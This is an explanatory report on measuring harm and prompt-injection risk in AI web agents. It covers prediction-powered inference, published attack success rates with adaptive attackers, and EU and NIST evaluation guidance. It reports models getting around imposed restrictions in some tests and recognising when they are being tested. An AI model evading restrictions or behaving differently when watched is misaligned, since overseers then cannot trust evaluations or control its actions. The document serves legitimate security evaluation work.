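*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of trusted results to correct a large set of results that are easier to collect. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and researchers now use it to combine judge models' scores with human feedback, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). It can also combine replica runs with live-sandbox runs.

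Let f be the cheap score for a task, equal to 1 if the agent does harm on the replica and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y be the result of the same task in the live sandbox, scored in the same way. The evaluator has cheap scores for N tasks and both scores for a separate random sample of n tasks. The estimated rate of harm is

average of f over the N tasks + average of (Y − f) over the n tasks

The second term measures how far the replica is wrong on average, and adding it removes that bias.

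Suppose the agent makes an unwanted purchase in 450 of 10,000 replica runs, or 4.5%. The evaluator then draws 500 other tasks at random from the same population and runs each one on both the replica and the live web.

| | Harm in the live sandbox | No harm in the live sandbox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on the replica | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No harm on the replica | 14 | 466 | 480 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

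The live rate is 30/500, or 6%, and the replica rate on the same tasks is 20/500, or 4%. The correction is therefore 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 4.5% + 2% = 6.5%. This estimate is a little higher than the live rate because the replica scores suggest that these 500 tasks were slightly safer than usual.

The replica's main benefit is precision. The 95% interval is about 4.8% to 8.2%, compared with 3.9% to 8.1% from the live runs alone. Without the replica, the evaluator would need about 750 live runs instead of 500 to get the same precision.

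That saving depends on the replica and the live sandbox usually giving the same result for the same task. If the replica's 20 harmful runs had included none of the 30 that were harmful live, the correction would still have been 2 percentage points, but the interval would have been wider than with the live runs alone. PPI++, a later version of the method, reduces this problem by giving the replica's scores less weight when they are less informative.

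The live tasks also have to be a random sample. If the evaluator leaves out every website with a bot check, the correction applies only to websites without one. If the evaluator chooses live runs because earlier results looked suspicious, the basic formula does not work, although statisticians have developed versions that allow for this kind of selection.

Prediction-powered inference helps little with very rare harms. Suppose the replica and the live sandbox agree on all 500 tasks. The estimated correction is zero, with no apparent uncertainty, but by the 3/n rule they could still disagree on up to 0.6% of tasks. If the developer wants to show that fewer than one booking in 10,000 goes wrong, that uncertainty is 60 times the limit.

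### What developers' attack rates support

Developers publish attack rates from very different tests. The table gives results for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

| Agent and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, 110 browser environments | 10 per environment | Off | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 environments |
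| Claude Fable 5.1, same environments | 10 per environment | Strongest setting | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 14 computer-use scenarios with an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | On or off | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect prompt injections | Not reported | Not reported | About 2.9%, if the score is the share resisted |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised injections, tested by Chen and colleagues | Up to 64 per task | No added detector | 92.87% of tasks |

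We can't use these rates to rank the three companies. Anthropic's 2.64% is a share of attempts, while Chen and colleagues' 92.87% is a share of tasks. The attackers, pages and goals also differ.

Anthropic's browser result is strong evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 has a low failure rate against injections developed for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The agent ran in the harness of a real product, Claude Cowork, and a program checked whether each attack had succeeded. Under these conditions, Fable 5.1 failed less often than Claude Fable 5, both with and without safeguards. But the ten attempts reused existing injections, so attackers had no chance to learn from Fable 5.1's behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would withstand an attacker who revised the injections against it.

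The two browser results also don't cover customers who use Claude Cowork with only some of its safeguards on. Cowork always checks what the agent reads for injections, so no customer uses the version with safeguards off. The strongest setting, called auto mode, adds a second check on the agent's actions. Customers who don't turn it on have only the first check.

The results also depended on a safeguard for a different danger, which passes requests that seem to involve a cyberattack or biological risk to an older Claude model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts without injection safeguards, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model took over and less than 1% of the time when it didn't. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of the successful attacks.

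The computer-use test is better evidence about attackers with resources, because the attacker could optimise its injections for the test scenarios. The attacker succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts, but in two different scenarios out of 14. The 0.07% success rate per attempt is the relevant figure for a single attempt by a stranger. If the concern is a persistent attacker, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded matters more, although 14 scenarios are too few to estimate it precisely.

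A count such as "200 attempts" does not fully describe an attacker's budget. Anthropic's coding tests used two versions of an attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan. Both made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios, but the newer one had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without injection safeguards.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Newer attacker |
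|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the newer one. The test used coding tasks, so the rates don't apply to browsing, but an evaluator of any agent has to describe the attacker's quality as well as the number of attempts. Anthropic considers the test easier for attackers than real conditions, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact target and risks detection with every attempt.

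Attack success still depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

A rate of zero is even easier to over-read. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were an independent random sample, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. In Anthropic's later test of 110 environments, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and none with auto mode on. Both results suggest good protection against the attacks tested, but not that the problem is solved. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment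 succeeded about 1% of the time despite the safeguards, and Anthropic said that this was still a meaningful risk.

OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna on tests of indirect prompt injection, according to Bao Yilong's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The tests used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding attacks. Bao doesn't give the number of attempts, describe the safeguards, or say whether the agents were using a browser. The scores therefore don't support a claim about how either model would withstand a particular attacker on the web, but they do support a comparison of the two on this test if the difference isn't due to chance.

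In a separate test of whether models obey restrictions, Sol got around them in 28% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, and Luna in 15.9%, so both models can fail in this way. OpenAI cautioned that the tests left out system-level controls and that models increasingly recognise test situations, which makes the results a weaker guide to behaviour outside the test.

The figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that the model is vulnerable to an attacker with 64 attempts and detailed feedback. It doesn't show how vulnerable a Google browser product with its own safeguards would be. Multiplying the figure by an exposure rate from Google's search of Common Crawl wouldn't give the risk to Google's customers, because nobody had revised the attacks in that archive by testing them on this model.

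### What official guidance asks for

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under this chapter, developers should run evaluations whose results are sound within the test (internal validity), hold outside it (external validity) and can be reproduced. Evaluators should also match the expected conditions of use, including the software and tools around the model. For a web agent, a snapshot test of the model alone would rarely meet that standard.

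The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under the 2023 version, organisations should demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and document how far the results generalise. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

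Neither the EU code nor the NIST framework sets an acceptable rate of wrong purchases or deleted emails. The developer has to choose a limit and then run enough tests to support it. If the limit for the rail agent were one wrong purchase in 10,000 bookings, the developer would need about 30,000 independent test bookings with no wrong purchases.
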